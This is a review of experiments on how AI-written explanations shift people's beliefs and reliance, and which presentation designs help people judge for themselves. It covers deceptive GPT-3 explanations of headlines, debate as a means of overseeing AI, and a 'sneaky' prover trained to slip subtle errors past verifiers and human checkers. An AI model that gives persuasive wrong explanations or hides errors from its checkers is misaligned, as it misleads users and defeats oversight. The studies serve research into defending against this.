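An explanation that gives no evidence for a proposal can still change what people believe about it. In an experiment with news headlines, an AI system's wrong verdicts misled people more when they came with explanations, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, though most of the harm came from the verdicts themselves. More detailed explanations have changed more minds than brief ones, both for better and for worse. Researchers know much less about how explanations affect people's wider views, or how long these effects last.

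### Four beliefs an explanation can change

Suppose a walker photographs a plant with white flowers. An app tells her that it is hemlock, which is poisonous, and gives the purple blotches on its stem as the reason. This could change her beliefs about:

- The proposal: this plant is hemlock.
- The system's reliability: the app is good at identifying plants.
- Her own competence: she can now recognise hemlock herself.
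- The world beyond this case: hemlock has purple blotches, and plants without them are something else.

She can be right about one of these and wrong about another. If the app correctly says "hemlock" but gives the white flowers as its reason, she will avoid this plant but also worry about harmless plants with white flowers. If she decides that a plant without visible blotches must be safe, she may later poison herself without consulting the app. An experiment that recorded only whether she accepted the app's answer would count both cases as successes.

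Most studies measure the first belief, because researchers can simply ask for it before and after people see the explanation.

### True and false headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 11,780 judgements of news headlines from 589 Americans. Each person rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system told them whether the headline was true or false, and they could revise their rating.

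Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had asked GPT-3 to finish sentences that began with phrases such as "This is false because". Everyone received some right and some wrong verdicts. The researchers call an explanation for a wrong verdict "deceptive".

The table shows people's average belief in the headlines after the verdict, calculated from the paper's regression.

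| Headline | Right verdict | Right verdict, explained | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| Gap | 1.94 | 2.16 | 0.22 | −0.28 |

A wrong verdict alone lowered belief in true headlines by about a point compared with a right one, and raised belief in false headlines by 0.71. Explanations pushed both a further 0.25 points in the wrong direction. That was enough to reverse the order, so that people believed the false headlines more than the true ones. (The paper reports effects of 0.32 and 0.72 points. These measure how differently explanations worked in different conditions, so they are larger than the change in belief itself.)

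Explanations also helped people when the verdict was right, widening the gap between true and false headlines by 0.22 points. When the verdict was wrong, they narrowed it by 0.50. If the AI is right about a share p of headlines and these effects stay fixed, explanations change the average gap by:

0.22p − 0.50(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above about 69%. The threshold is rough, but here too, the value of an explanation depends on the AI's accuracy.

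Explanations made less difference when a separate group of 610 people judged trivia statements. Adding explanations to wrong verdicts had no significant effect. The wrong verdicts alone had already persuaded people, who then rated false statements at 3.48 and true ones at 2.43. They may have had so little idea of the answers that they took the AI's word.

Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because the deceptive ones changed people's ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points more. They suggest that novelty or emotion may make false claims more persuasive, as it does for fake news. Another explanation is that people who already lean towards the correct answer learn little from an honest explanation, whereas a deceptive one contradicts what they believe. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can also go up by only one point but down by three.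 The comparison therefore doesn't show that a false argument is more convincing than an equally surprising true one.

### More detail, more changed minds

Danry and colleagues compared giving an explanation with giving none. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave everyone an explanation and varied its detail and how confident it sounded. Their 304 participants rated factual claims and controversial opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and could then change their rating.

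A brief response contained one fact and one source, while a detailed one contained at least two of each, plus statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain or assertive ("Undoubtedly").

Detailed responses moved beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than brief ones, and made the odds of changing sides about 2.4 times as high. A plain tone moved beliefs 5.8 points further than a hedged tone, and an assertive tone moved them 3.4 points further than a hedged one. Only the plain tone clearly made people more likely to change sides. Wu and colleagues suspect that people resist an AI that sounds too confident.

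The AI was always right about the factual claims, so the accuracy of people who followed it rose from 63% to 80%. But the experiment can't show whether the same detail would have misled them if the AI had been wrong.

The opinion task is more troubling because people moved towards whichever side the researchers had assigned to the AI. It supported each person's view half the time and opposed it half the time, yet agreement with it rose from 50% to 65%. By the evidential test in the last section, the side the AI took was no evidence of which view was right, though some of the facts it cited may have deserved weight.

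Counting only the people who switched sides would have missed much of this influence. In 21% of responses, people switched to the AI's side. In another 29%, they already agreed with the AI and became more certain, and in 9% they still disagreed but less strongly. In 19%, people moved away from the AI's position, and many of them had misread which side it was on.

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, found that detail had a larger effect on political judgements. They asked 124 people to each classify three short news excerpts as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. People then saw GPT-4o's label with either a one-sentence explanation or three bullet points, and classified the excerpt again.

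People changed 7.5% of their answers after a brief explanation and 19.9% after a detailed one. Of those who initially disagreed with GPT-4o, 15% adopted its label after a brief explanation and 42% after a detailed one.

The excerpts had no certain right answers, so the researchers compared people's labels with a standard rating of each publisher's politics.

| Change in the person's answer | Brief explanation | Detailed explanation |
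|---|---|---|
| To the publisher's rating | 5 | 14 |
| Away from the publisher's rating | 5 | 14 |
| Between two other labels | 4 | 9 |
| No change | 172 | 149 |

Detailed explanations moved people toward the publisher's rating exactly as often as away from it. GPT-4o's labels matched that rating only about half the time, so we would expect this result if people responded to how thorough the argument seemed.

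The estimate is imprecise because there were only 51 changes in total. Detailed explanations multiplied the odds of changing an answer by a factor whose confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 6.9. GPT-4o also wrote the two kinds of explanation separately, and its labels differed between them for eight of the 60 articles, though excluding those articles made little difference. Some moves away from the publisher's rating may have been improvements, since a left-leaning publisher can print a neutral paragraph. Two trained annotators who read the same excerpts matched the publishers' ratings 90% and 82% of the time.

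### Do people read the reasons?

People can be persuaded by an explanation they have only skimmed. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 people predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. They chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and made a final choice. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 43% of the time. They switched more often when the AI was right (48%) than when it was wrong (34%), so they had some ability to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

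The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling readers to choose the opposite of what the AI suggested. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Across the experiment, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 45% of cases.

People who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than twenty. This counts against the researchers' initial suspicion that participants weren't taking the task seriously, although the quick answers may have been for easier students. The hidden instruction was also in the easiest case, where everyone tested had already chosen the AI's answer. Someone who has just chosen "graduate" and sees the AI agree has little reason to keep reading, so the 87% figure doesn't measure how closely people read when the AI contradicts them.

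The form of an explanation seemed to matter even when the content was the same. The system could show which facts about a student had counted most by highlighting them in a table, drawing a bar chart or writing a paragraph. The odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with the paragraph as with no explanation, and about 4.9 times as high with the chart. Highlighting made no clear difference.

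These estimates are very uncertain (the one for paragraphs could be anywhere from 2 to 22). The researchers also tested paragraphs and charts in a later round with a different prediction model, so the form of the explanation wasn't the only thing that changed. Still, people with no previous experience of AI followed the paragraphs to a worrying degree, switching 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

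### Does the content of the reasons matter?

If people only skim explanations, perhaps any reason would be enough. The best-known evidence for this predates language models. In a 1978 study by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, experimenters asked people at a university copying machine to let them go first. Some experimenters gave no reason, some gave a real one, and others gave the empty reason that they had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a copying machine. The table shows how many people agreed.

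| Reason given | To copy 5 pages | To copy 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

In this experiment, an empty reason made people more likely to agree to a small favour (first column), but it did no better than no reason when the favour was large enough to be a nuisance (second column). People seem to have listened more carefully when agreeing was more trouble. Danry and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that the mere presence of a reason can influence people, but only the first column supports this. The experiment also measured whether people did a stranger a favour, which they can do without believing anything new.

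In 2019, Eiband and colleagues found that "placebic" explanations of software, which convey no information, could affect trust about as much as real ones. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) describes that result and reports a test of invented reasons that sounded informative.

In one study, 80 participants guessed whether old entries in the Eurovision Song Contest had come first or last. They then saw predictions from a simulated AI that was right half the time. For one group, ChatGPT justified each prediction using a randomly chosen line from the song. One explanation praised the singer's "emotive delivery", and nobody remarked on it, although the researchers had told people that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics.

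The invented reasons didn't make people follow the AI more. Both groups switched in about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Reported trust was slightly higher with the reasons (−0.22 versus −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2), but the difference wasn't significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

Most participants never changed an answer, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect on their choices. It also can't show whether genuine explanations would have been more convincing, because no group received them.

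In *ChatGPT's Advice Drives Moral Judgments With or Without Justification* (2025), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl report that people followed ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma no more readily when it came with an argument. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser. They suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, people may have followed the advice, with or without an argument, mainly because they wanted someone else to decide.

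Danry and colleagues found a case where an explanation's content did matter. They distinguished explanations that would establish the verdict if true from those that wouldn't. For example, suppose a false headline says that a city has banned diesel cars. The explanation "This is true because the council's ban took effect in March" is logically valid, though the fact is made up. "This is true because diesel cars pollute more than petrol cars" is invalid, because diesel cars could pollute more even if the city hadn't banned them.

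The paper reports a significant effect of invalid arguments on belief in false headlines (−0.35, p = .02). Its regression implies that people rated these headlines at about 2.35 after an invalid argument and 2.58 after a valid one. The rating after an invalid argument was about the same as after a wrong verdict with no explanation. But when the AI wrongly called a true headline false, invalid arguments were as persuasive as valid ones. People may need less persuading to doubt a claim than to accept one. The experiment used only 28 headlines, though, so a few unusual ones could have affected this result.

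Readers can therefore notice some faults just by reading an explanation. In the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, too, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. But readers can't detect an invented council vote from the text alone, and those who don't look it up may count it as evidence.

Readers who take a long list of facts as a sign of care may be most impressed by the arguments with the most errors. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. The models were most persuasive when they packed their arguments with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

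### The same reasons in a different tone

People also respond to how a system words its reasons. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) ran three experiments in which people saw AI-written text first in a neutral tone and then in another tone, such as formal, authoritative or humorous. A comparison group saw the neutral tone twice.

In the first study, 292 people rated how much they wanted to watch fictional films after reading AI-written advertisements. The tone of the advertisements made no clear difference to the ratings overall (p = .18). Older people tended to raise their ratings after a formal advertisement and lower them after a romantic one, but the correlations were modest (0.31 in each direction). 37% of participants said the advertisements hadn't influenced them at all, often because the text contained too little useful information.

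Tone had a more general effect in the second experiment, where 338 people read arguments about controversial questions such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. In the third experiment, 215 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and the effect of tone depended on the reader.

It is hard to change the tone of a text without changing what it claims. The neutral version of one advertisement said the film "presents a dramatic narrative", while the formal version called the story "sure to captivate and inspire". Some of the effect attributed to tone may therefore come from the extra praise.

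### Trust in the system and in oneself

Evidence on the second and third beliefs is weaker. Danry and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were more easily misled by its wrong verdicts, but trust didn't make the explanations more effective. They asked about trust at the end of the experiment, so the result doesn't show that trust made people easier to persuade. Some may have trusted the system because it had persuaded them.

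Explanations could also make people overrate their own judgement. In the news experiment, Wang and colleagues found that people's average confidence in their answers rose from 5.29 to 5.75 out of seven after they saw GPT-4o's label and reasons. Confidence rose by almost the same amount when the label matched the publisher's rating (0.46) as when it didn't (0.45).

The explanations may not have caused this increase in confidence. Everyone in the study saw one, and people might feel surer just from considering an excerpt a second time or seeing a label that agreed with theirs. Detailed explanations didn't raise confidence significantly more than brief ones. Similarly, in the experiment with logic problems, people overestimated their scores whether or not they saw the AI's reasoning.

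People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that these people were overconfident. But the finding is hard to interpret because participants seem to have rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback. A confident paragraph about diesel bans, for example, may have made people feel well informed about the topic.

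Being reflective didn't clearly protect people either. Danry and colleagues gave participants puzzles with tempting wrong answers, a common test of whether someone stops to think. They did not find that high scorers were less affected by deceptive explanations.

### What people carry into other decisions

The walker who learns that hemlock has purple blotches will use that rule on plants never checked with the app. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this kind of learning in *Expl(AI)ned*. In one experiment, lay people played an abstract investment game, and in another, property professionals estimated the asking prices of real German apartments. Participants worked without AI, with an AI's predictions alone, or with its predictions and an explanation of which features had influenced those predictions.

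The explanations changed how much weight people gave to different pieces of information. They also changed people's general ideas about what mattered, and these changes carried over to related tasks the AI had not explained.

People were more willing to revise their ideas when an explanation fitted what they already believed. Suppose an estate agent overrates balconies. When the AI gives a balcony a lot of weight, she takes this as confirmation and overrates them further. When it gives a balcony very little weight, she pays less attention. After many apartments, she could be more mistaken than when she started, even if every explanation accurately described how the AI reached its estimate.

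Even faithful explanations carry this risk. An explanation of which features moved a prediction describes the model, but people can easily read it as a description of the property market. If the model predicts low prices in one district because its data happened to include many run-down flats there, the agent may conclude that the district itself lowers prices. She could then apply that belief to a renovated flat there when no AI is involved.

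On the other hand, people can also learn true things this way, and an experienced agent might want exactly that from a good model.

### Which effects last?

Most of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes. Danry and colleagues asked people to revise their ratings right after reading the explanation, and call for longer studies of repeated exposure. The experiments on detail, news bias, student outcomes and tone also compared answers within a single session. People may have forgotten the diesel ban by the next morning, or remembered the claim but forgotten that it came from an AI.

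Bauer and colleagues provide evidence that an explanation meant to support one decision can also affect how people handle later tasks. Their evidence does not show that this effect lasts for weeks.

The clearest evidence that changes in belief last comes from the political conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that more than a third of the change in attitudes remained. Those people had discussed an issue at length with a model that was trying to persuade them. None of the experiments on short explanations of single proposals followed people for that long.

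## Which ways of presenting reasons help users judge for themselves?

Making people think before they see an AI system's answer has reduced over-reliance in some experiments, and reading a debate between two AI systems has helped people judge factual claims. Neither works reliably, and both take more effort than reading a recommendation. Giving people more explanations, even in a conversation where they can ask questions, has mostly made them agree with the AI more often.

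### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Someone who has already thought about a problem can compare the AI's answer with their own thinking. Researchers call designs that make people stop and think "cognitive forcing functions". The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name a second possible diagnosis before accepting the first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three designs that initially withheld an AI's suggestion with designs that showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in photographs of meals and choose a replacement. In one design they answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The simulated AI gave correct suggestions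 for 75% of the meals.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 48% of the time with the forcing designs and 64% with the immediate ones. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with the forcing designs and 8% with the immediate ones. People who had no AI found it in 49% of the same cases, so wrong suggestions made people much less accurate even with the forcing designs.

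Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. These figures imply that people accepted about 67% of right suggestions with forcing and 72% without it. Discernment therefore rose from roughly 8 points to 19. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the additional right suggestions that people rejected cancelled out most of the benefit.

People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. A company that picked the design its users preferred could therefore easily pick the wrong one. The forcing designs helped people more if they enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

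Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence (n = 373) in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. Answering first also made little difference to final accuracy in the skin-diagnosis experiments.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions designed to make people think critically about the plans that AI systems now often show with their work. In an online experiment, 214 people reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the tasks contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth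 was asked no questions.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumption questions because people given them accepted fewer faulty drafts than people given the "what if" questions. But the comparison that matters to a designer is with people who had no questions, and neither group differed significantly from them. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption questions looked harmful, with less than half the odds of an accurate review (odds ratio 0.45).

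The uneven group sizes are another reason for caution. The researchers assigned people to the four groups in turn, but 60 people finished in the group without questions and only 45 in the group with the assumption questions. If less patient people gave up, those who remained may have been more careful to begin with. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

People can also work on part of a problem without seeing the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on questions where the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points (not significant) when it was wrong. This imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the AI's answers. The drawback is that someone has to divide the question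 into parts that people can answer separately.

### Showing how sure the AI is

A system can tell users how confident it is in each answer, though its confidence can be poorly calibrated, just as a person's can.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, then saw a scripted AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their own. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues call a label calibrated if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true.

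People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated confidence labels and by 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated ones. They were more likely to give up a right answer when the AI contradicted it with high confidence. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one with low confidence, they kept their own answer more often than they corrected it.

These results show that people follow confidence labels, but they don't show that people can tell good labels from bad ones. Everyone saw a mix of both. Of the 15 high or low labels, eight correctly indicated whether to trust the AI and seven indicated the opposite. Someone who always trusted "high" and doubted "low" would do well on those eight and badly on the other seven without noticing the difference.

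The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answers without labels, so it can't measure how much the labels added. The calibrated and miscalibrated labels came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so the puzzles may explain some of the difference in results between the two kinds of label.

Users also need confidence that is clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. A system that is right 70% of the time and says "70% sure" about every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers better when the wording matched this kind of internal confidence signal.

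Of these designs, a confidence label takes users the least effort because they can read it in a second, but it is harder for developers to produce a reliable one. In the smartwatch study, GPT-4's stated confidence had no clear relationship with whether its recommendations were right.

### Splitting the advice into parts

Some systems combine several kinds of data, such as a patient's scan and medical history. If the system shows what each kind of data suggests, a disagreement between them could warn the user that the overall answer is doubtful.

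*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people, who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times: from the photographs, from the specifications and from both. Everyone saw the overall verdict. Half the participants also saw the two separate verdicts, and half of each group saw written explanations. The acceptance rates in the table are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong decisions.

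| Shown | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Discernment | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.3% | 11.5 points | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.3 points | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 11.8 points | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points when people saw only the overall verdict, and by 3.8 points when they also saw the separate verdicts. Decisions improved because people accepted more of the right verdicts, but they did not get measurably better at catching wrong ones. GPT-5.1 was right about 75% of the cars, so anyone who accepted every verdict would have done better than all four groups.

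When the separate verdicts agreed with each other, showing them raised people's acceptance of right verdicts from 70.8% to 80.0% but lowered the share of wrong verdicts people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the separate verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference.

People seem to have treated agreement between the separate verdicts as confirmation from a second source, though both came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. The researchers also chose the cars so that GPT-5.1 was right 75% of the time whether its separate verdicts agreed or not. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the overall verdict was right.

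That choice makes the result about agreement convincing, but it also makes the study an unfair test of the design. Disagreement didn't indicate that the system was more likely to be wrong, so ignoring it was sensible. The separate verdicts might help in a system whose parts disagree more often when it is wrong. The paper suggests showing them only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict implies about the system's reliability.

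### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical option is to leave out the recommendation. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the user decides which possible answers to consider and the system supplies evidence for and against each. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with the usual approach, "recommend and defend", in which the system gives an answer and explains why it is correct.

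*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) builds a system of this kind using the "weight of evidence", which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The weight is positive when the evidence supports an answer (a ratio above 1) and negative when it counts against it (a ratio below 1). Suppose 60% of melanomas have an irregular border, compared with 20% of harmless moles. An irregular border has a likelihood ratio of 3 and counts in favour of melanoma. If 10% of melanomas and 50% of harmless moles are a single even colour, that feature has a ratio of 1/5 and counts against melanoma. If the features are independent, a mole with both has a combined ratio of 3/5, which is weak evidence that it is harmless. An ordinary explanation of a melanoma diagnosis might mention only the border.

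*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) tested whether people make better decisions when they see evidence of this sort without a recommendation. It compared them with people who had no AI and people who saw both recommendations and evidence. Those who saw only evidence made little use of it and didn't make significantly better decisions.

The system showed evidence only when people asked for it, which may explain part of the result. Someone who already favours an answer can decide without opening the evidence against it. Showing both sides automatically would remove that problem, but people might still skim the text, as they do with other explanations. Evaluative AI also gives users more work, because they have to weigh the evidence themselves instead of checking a conclusion.

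### Debate between two AI systems

In debate, AI systems argue for different answers, and each has an incentive to find the flaws in the other's case. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who hears both sides should get better evidence than one who hears a single persuasive argument.

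Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran the newest test with human judges. It covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The procedure had four steps:

1. A judge sees two conflicting statements, one true and one false, and chooses between them.
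2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defend one statement. They write at the same time, in three rounds of up to 100 words each, and can read the earlier rounds.
3. The judge reads the debate.
4. The judge chooses again and reports how confident they are.

The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which one copy of the model argues for one statement and the judge can ask it questions. They had the model argue for true statements as well as false ones, so consultancy resembles an ordinary explained proposal from a system that can argue for both true and false claims.

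About half the judges in each group began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Two other groups discussed the debate after reading it, and the table shows their accuracy before the discussion.

| What judges saw | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate (later discussed with people) | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate (later discussed with two AI systems) | 50.5% | 54.3% |
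| One advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement in the first group is statistically significant (p = .028), but its size is partly misleading because the group started well below 50%, and its members could have improved by about 9 points just by guessing after the debate. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges. With so few, a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% scored by those who heard one advocate.

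Combining the three groups that read debates gives firmer support. Accuracy among their roughly 324 judges rose from about 48% to 59%. People seem to learn something from a debate, though 59% accuracy is still not very good when choosing between two statements.

Discussing the debate afterwards barely improved judges' accuracy. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers instead combined judges' separate answers in a vote that gave more confident judges more weight. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made only 28% of the judgements.

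Earlier experiments also give mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate consistently beat consultancy, and that human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. According to Carro and colleagues, debate helped in other experiments when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see, but short debates without full access to the text didn't help. When the debaters had no extra information, judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

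Weaker AI models are not a dependable substitute for human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance (p = .068).

Debate is also slow. A judge has to read as many as 600 words to assess one statement, about three times the length of the step-by-step GPT-4 explanations that the radiologists read. That much reading may be reasonable for an important decision or for checking a sample of an AI system's work, but few people would read a debate before each of the hundreds of actions a coding agent takes.

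### Training models to write checkable solutions

The designs so far change what the user sees. Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

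The researchers' alternative uses two language models. The "prover" writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" estimates whether each one is correct. Training alternates between them:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers and solutions from earlier provers.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover earns one for wrong solutions that convince it.
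3. The sneaky solutions become part of the training material for a new verifier, and the cycle starts again.

Kirchner and colleagues take the two properties of an ideal result from the theory of computer-checked proofs. Completeness means the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from provers trained to fool it. Neither property holds perfectly in practice.

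Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions more quickly and accurately. This is encouraging because the training used only small models, not people, as checkers.

By the end of training, people could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as the untrained model's, and the prover's answers were correct much more often. But the prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

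The sneaky prover also improved. Its mistakes became subtler, such as a single wrong step in turning a sentence into an equation, and people caught them less often in later rounds. The researchers warn, however, that this comparison comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A developer who uses this method also creates a model that is good at hiding errors. That model could be useful for training reviewers but would be bad to release.

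The verifier's size also matters. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

The reward for correctness is essential. In experiments, a prover's accuracy could fall below 20% when it was rewarded only for convincing a small verifier. Training a model on human approval carries a similar risk, because the model can learn to make its wrong answers more convincing.

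A newer method, described in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check. The solver doesn't change, so its accuracy doesn't suffer. The paper reports clearer solutions but leaves tests with human readers to future work.

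It is also unclear how far either method would extend beyond mathematics. The training needs problems with known answers, and there is no known answer to whether a screening decision is fair or a staff rota is good. For such decisions, the verifier would have to learn from people's opinions, and the prover could then learn to exploit those opinions.

### Does the best format depend on the task?

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen and colleagues' retitled paper, compares the same kinds of support on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern, and on written logic problems from the LSAT.

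Adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not help people solve the visual puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. In a second experiment with 100 people, no form of support was significantly better than the AI's answer alone.

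The results for the logic problems look very different. Eighty people each solved ten problems with an AI that was right on six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed when right | Corrected when wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

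People given ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Explanations have rarely had both effects in any experiment. This was also the only group to be more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time.

One possible reason, based on Fok and Weld's account, is that a reader can compare a written argument with a written problem line by line, but a paragraph about shapes is harder to check against a picture. The experiments can't confirm this, because the two tasks also used different AI models. ChatGPT-5 may have explained the written problems better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained the visual puzzles.

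The LSAT experiment also needs repeating. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper reports the same test statistic for error correction and for accuracy, so one of them may be a copying mistake. Fernandes and colleagues used the same style of problem with 559 people and found that summaries of GPT-5's reasoning gave no benefit beyond its answers alone. Their experiment was much larger, so it should carry more weight for now.

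### Asking the AI questions

A fixed explanation may not address a user's particular doubts. In a conversation, users can raise those doubts, for instance by asking whether a loan applicant would still qualify with a lower income.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications. The AI was right on seven. Everyone made their own decision first, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise. One group had no explanations, and another could browse five types of explanation on a dashboard. Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat. For one of these groups, the chat followed Miller's idea by comparing the AI's reasons with the user's own. The last group could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4.

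The second and third columns cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The last column gives the average time for the whole session.

| Explanations | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
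| Scripted chat with user's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

Every kind of explanation made people much more likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and the effect was strongest with GPT-4. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Comparing the AI's reasons with the user's own didn't help either.

Deciding first didn't protect these people once they could explore the AI's reasons. Ignoring the explanations can't account for the result, because the software required people in the chat groups to view at least two types of explanation for each loan. The researchers suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The GPT-4 group fits that description, because its members were the worst at identifying which facts mattered most to the AI's predictions, even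 though they spent the longest asking about them.
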